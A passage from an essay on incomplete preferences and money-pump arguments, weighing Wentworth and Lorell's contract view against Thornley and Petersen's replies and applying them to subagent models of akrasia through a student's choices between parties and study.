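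Wentworth objected that an agent often doesn't know which swaps will come up. Thornley replied that an uncertain future can be treated as a gamble. Suppose the pepperoni stall opens with probability *s*, and the friends would use it whenever it was open. Swapping mushroom for anchovy then gives David an average of 3 − *s* instead of 1, and John an average of 1 + 2*s* instead of 2. If *s* is 0.8, both gain on average, so the rule excludes keeping the mushroom. If *s* is 0.25, John loses on average, so the friends may keep it. If the stall then opens, they would both have done better by swapping, but because of bad luck rather than a bad strategy.

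Thornley also argued that an agent has no reason to change its preferences, whether or not it can see a better sequence of swaps. If it can see one, it can follow it with its existing preferences, and if it can't, it won't know that it has lost anything. Wentworth and Lorell's contract needs somebody far-sighted to set the preferences of somebody short-sighted. They admit that this is odd for a pair of friends, but suggest that a designer or evolution might fill the far-sighted role.

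Even then, filling in the gaps doesn't always help. Suppose the student has to choose between the play and the concert without knowing what will follow. Half the time, taking the concert would later let her swap it for the play with a voucher. The other half, taking the play would later let her swap it for the concert with a voucher. If she takes the play with probability *p*, her chance of missing out on a better version of the ticket she took is

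0.5*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*) = 0.5,

whatever *p* is. A firm preference for one or the other would do her no good.

Petersen proves that the rule avoids dominated plans for agents that keep revising their plans and for agents that reason backwards from the end. Wentworth's main worry about these results, discussed at length below Petersen's post, is that the agent still completes its preferences, only sooner. It picks a plan at the start and from then on acts like an agent with a utility function that favours that plan.

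Petersen answers with the example of a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule starts walking towards the water, we can predict where it will end up, but that doesn't mean it prefers water. Tomorrow it may walk to the hay. Over time, its choices may not fit any single ranking of hay and water.

The rule can still make an agent look more decisive than it is. If the student gives up the play with its voucher for the concert, and then gets a surprise offer of a play ticket without one, the rule makes her refuse it. An onlooker will think she prefers the concert. But Petersen shows that this effect is limited when she can rank her options within groups but not between them, as with better and worse seats at plays and at concerts. The rule then always leaves her free to choose between the best of each group.

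Thornley and Petersen are right on the narrow question of loss, since a person with gaps in her preferences can avoid every dominated strategy she can foresee. But the two sides agree on more than it seems. If David and John planned all 100 evenings in advance, Petersen's rule would forbid them to keep both vetoes, because the plan in which David gives way a quarter of the time is better for both. They would not need to sign anything, but they would have to settle on a plan like this and stick to it.

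### Could the parts of a person make a contract?

The student's subagents might face the same problem as David and John, with Company having David's numbers and Marks having John's. Mushroom becomes an evening at home with the essay open and her phone in her hand, anchovy becomes a party, and pepperoni becomes a study evening with friends. The study evening is better for both motives than dithering at home. Under the contract, Marks would let her go to a party instead of dithering, and Company would let her leave some parties for study evenings.

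David and John have other people to hold them to their agreement, but Marks has no one to hold Company to theirs. If Company gets its extra parties and then refuses to leave any of them, Marks ends up with 100 points over the 100 evenings, compared with 120 if it had never agreed and 140 if Company had kept its word. Agreeing is worthwhile for Marks only if Company is more likely than not to keep the bargain.

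A personal rule like those Ainslie describes could partly enforce such a bargain, since the student may expect one breach to lead to others. But Minsky's experience of bribing himself suggests that these bargains are fragile. A subagent that controls her for an evening can take what it wants and leave the next one to deal with the consequences.

Some parts also lack the foresight to make a contract. A planner might be able to think about 100 evenings, but a phone habit only responds to boredom. Parts like that could still come to behave as if they had a contract, because reinforcement can produce an alliance that neither part planned, as it did in Sotala's cookie-baking robot. This works best when the benefit follows soon after the concession, but the student's better mark arrives weeks after she leaves the party.

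Evolution could have set the terms in advance, as Wentworth and Lorell suggest. This is plausible for old conflicts, such as the one between eating and escaping from a predator, but much less so for conflicts over essays and study evenings, which are too recent.

The parties also need similar expectations. Suppose Company rightly expects 80 evenings on which she could leave a party to study with friends, but Marks expects only 15. Company will accept a lottery only if its chance of having to give way is below a half. Marks expects fewer opportunities to benefit, so it will insist that this chance be more than two thirds. No lottery satisfies both, although both would gain from one if they agreed about the facts. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge the problem and suggest that bets or insurance might solve it, but it is hard to see what a desire for company could stake, since it has no money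 of its own.

Finally, some choices don't come up often enough for a contract to matter. The student in Joseph Raz's example, who couldn't rank a career as a lawyer against one as a clarinettist, may never have the chance to swap one for the other and back again. If she chooses law and is never offered a better musical career, she loses nothing by being unable to rank the two.

The contract argument gives a person a reason to settle some of her inner conflicts, but it is poor evidence that she has already done so. It applies best to someone who repeatedly faces the same trade-off, sees the results quickly and has some way of holding her motives to a bargain. Even then, the weights would partly reflect which motive bargained harder.

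### When control changes hands

A veto committee is also a poor model of akrasia, because all its members are present at every decision and none can act alone. When a student goes to a party against her own judgement, a part of her that wanted to stay in has lost control, which is different from a deadlock.

On Monday she pays £5 to exchange her party ticket for a quiet room in the library on Thursday. On Thursday evening she pays another £5 to change it back. She now has the ticket she started with and £10 less. If she does this every week, she will keep losing money as in a money pump, even though no trader has arranged the swaps. A committee in which Marks had a veto would never have made the second swap.

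Treating a ticket on Monday and a ticket on Thursday as different things would remove the loop from her preferences, as with the two versions of New York, but she would still be worse off by the standards of both days. On either day, if she had known that she would end up at the party, she would rather have kept the £10.

A reader of *Why Subagents?* similarly objected that unanimous agreement sounds like a well-unified mind, whereas people with a lot of akrasia have groups of subagents in a tug-of-war. Another reader replied that only some subagents are strong enough to block a given decision, and that if we ignore the rest, those subagents look like a committee with vetoes. This describes procrastination reasonably well, since she neither writes nor goes out. It doesn't fit a lapse, because the subagent that could block the party on Monday can't block it on Thursday.

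Offering someone swaps between two options would often show which condition she has. If she has a stable gap between them, she turns down a small payment to swap, whichever option she holds. If control passes between her subagents, she may pay to swap one day and pay to swap back on another. A gap can make a short-sighted person miss an improvement, but planning ahead is enough to prevent that. Planning ahead doesn't cure akrasia, because the student already had a plan on Monday.

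It is hard to say how much money or happiness people lose this way. Choi and colleagues found that more consistent people tended to be wealthier, as we would expect if inconsistency lost people money, but careful people may just be better both at saving and at answering 25 questions about budgets. The consistency score also can't separate the two conditions, because someone who chose at random between options she couldn't rank would lose points, and so would someone whose preferences changed halfway through.
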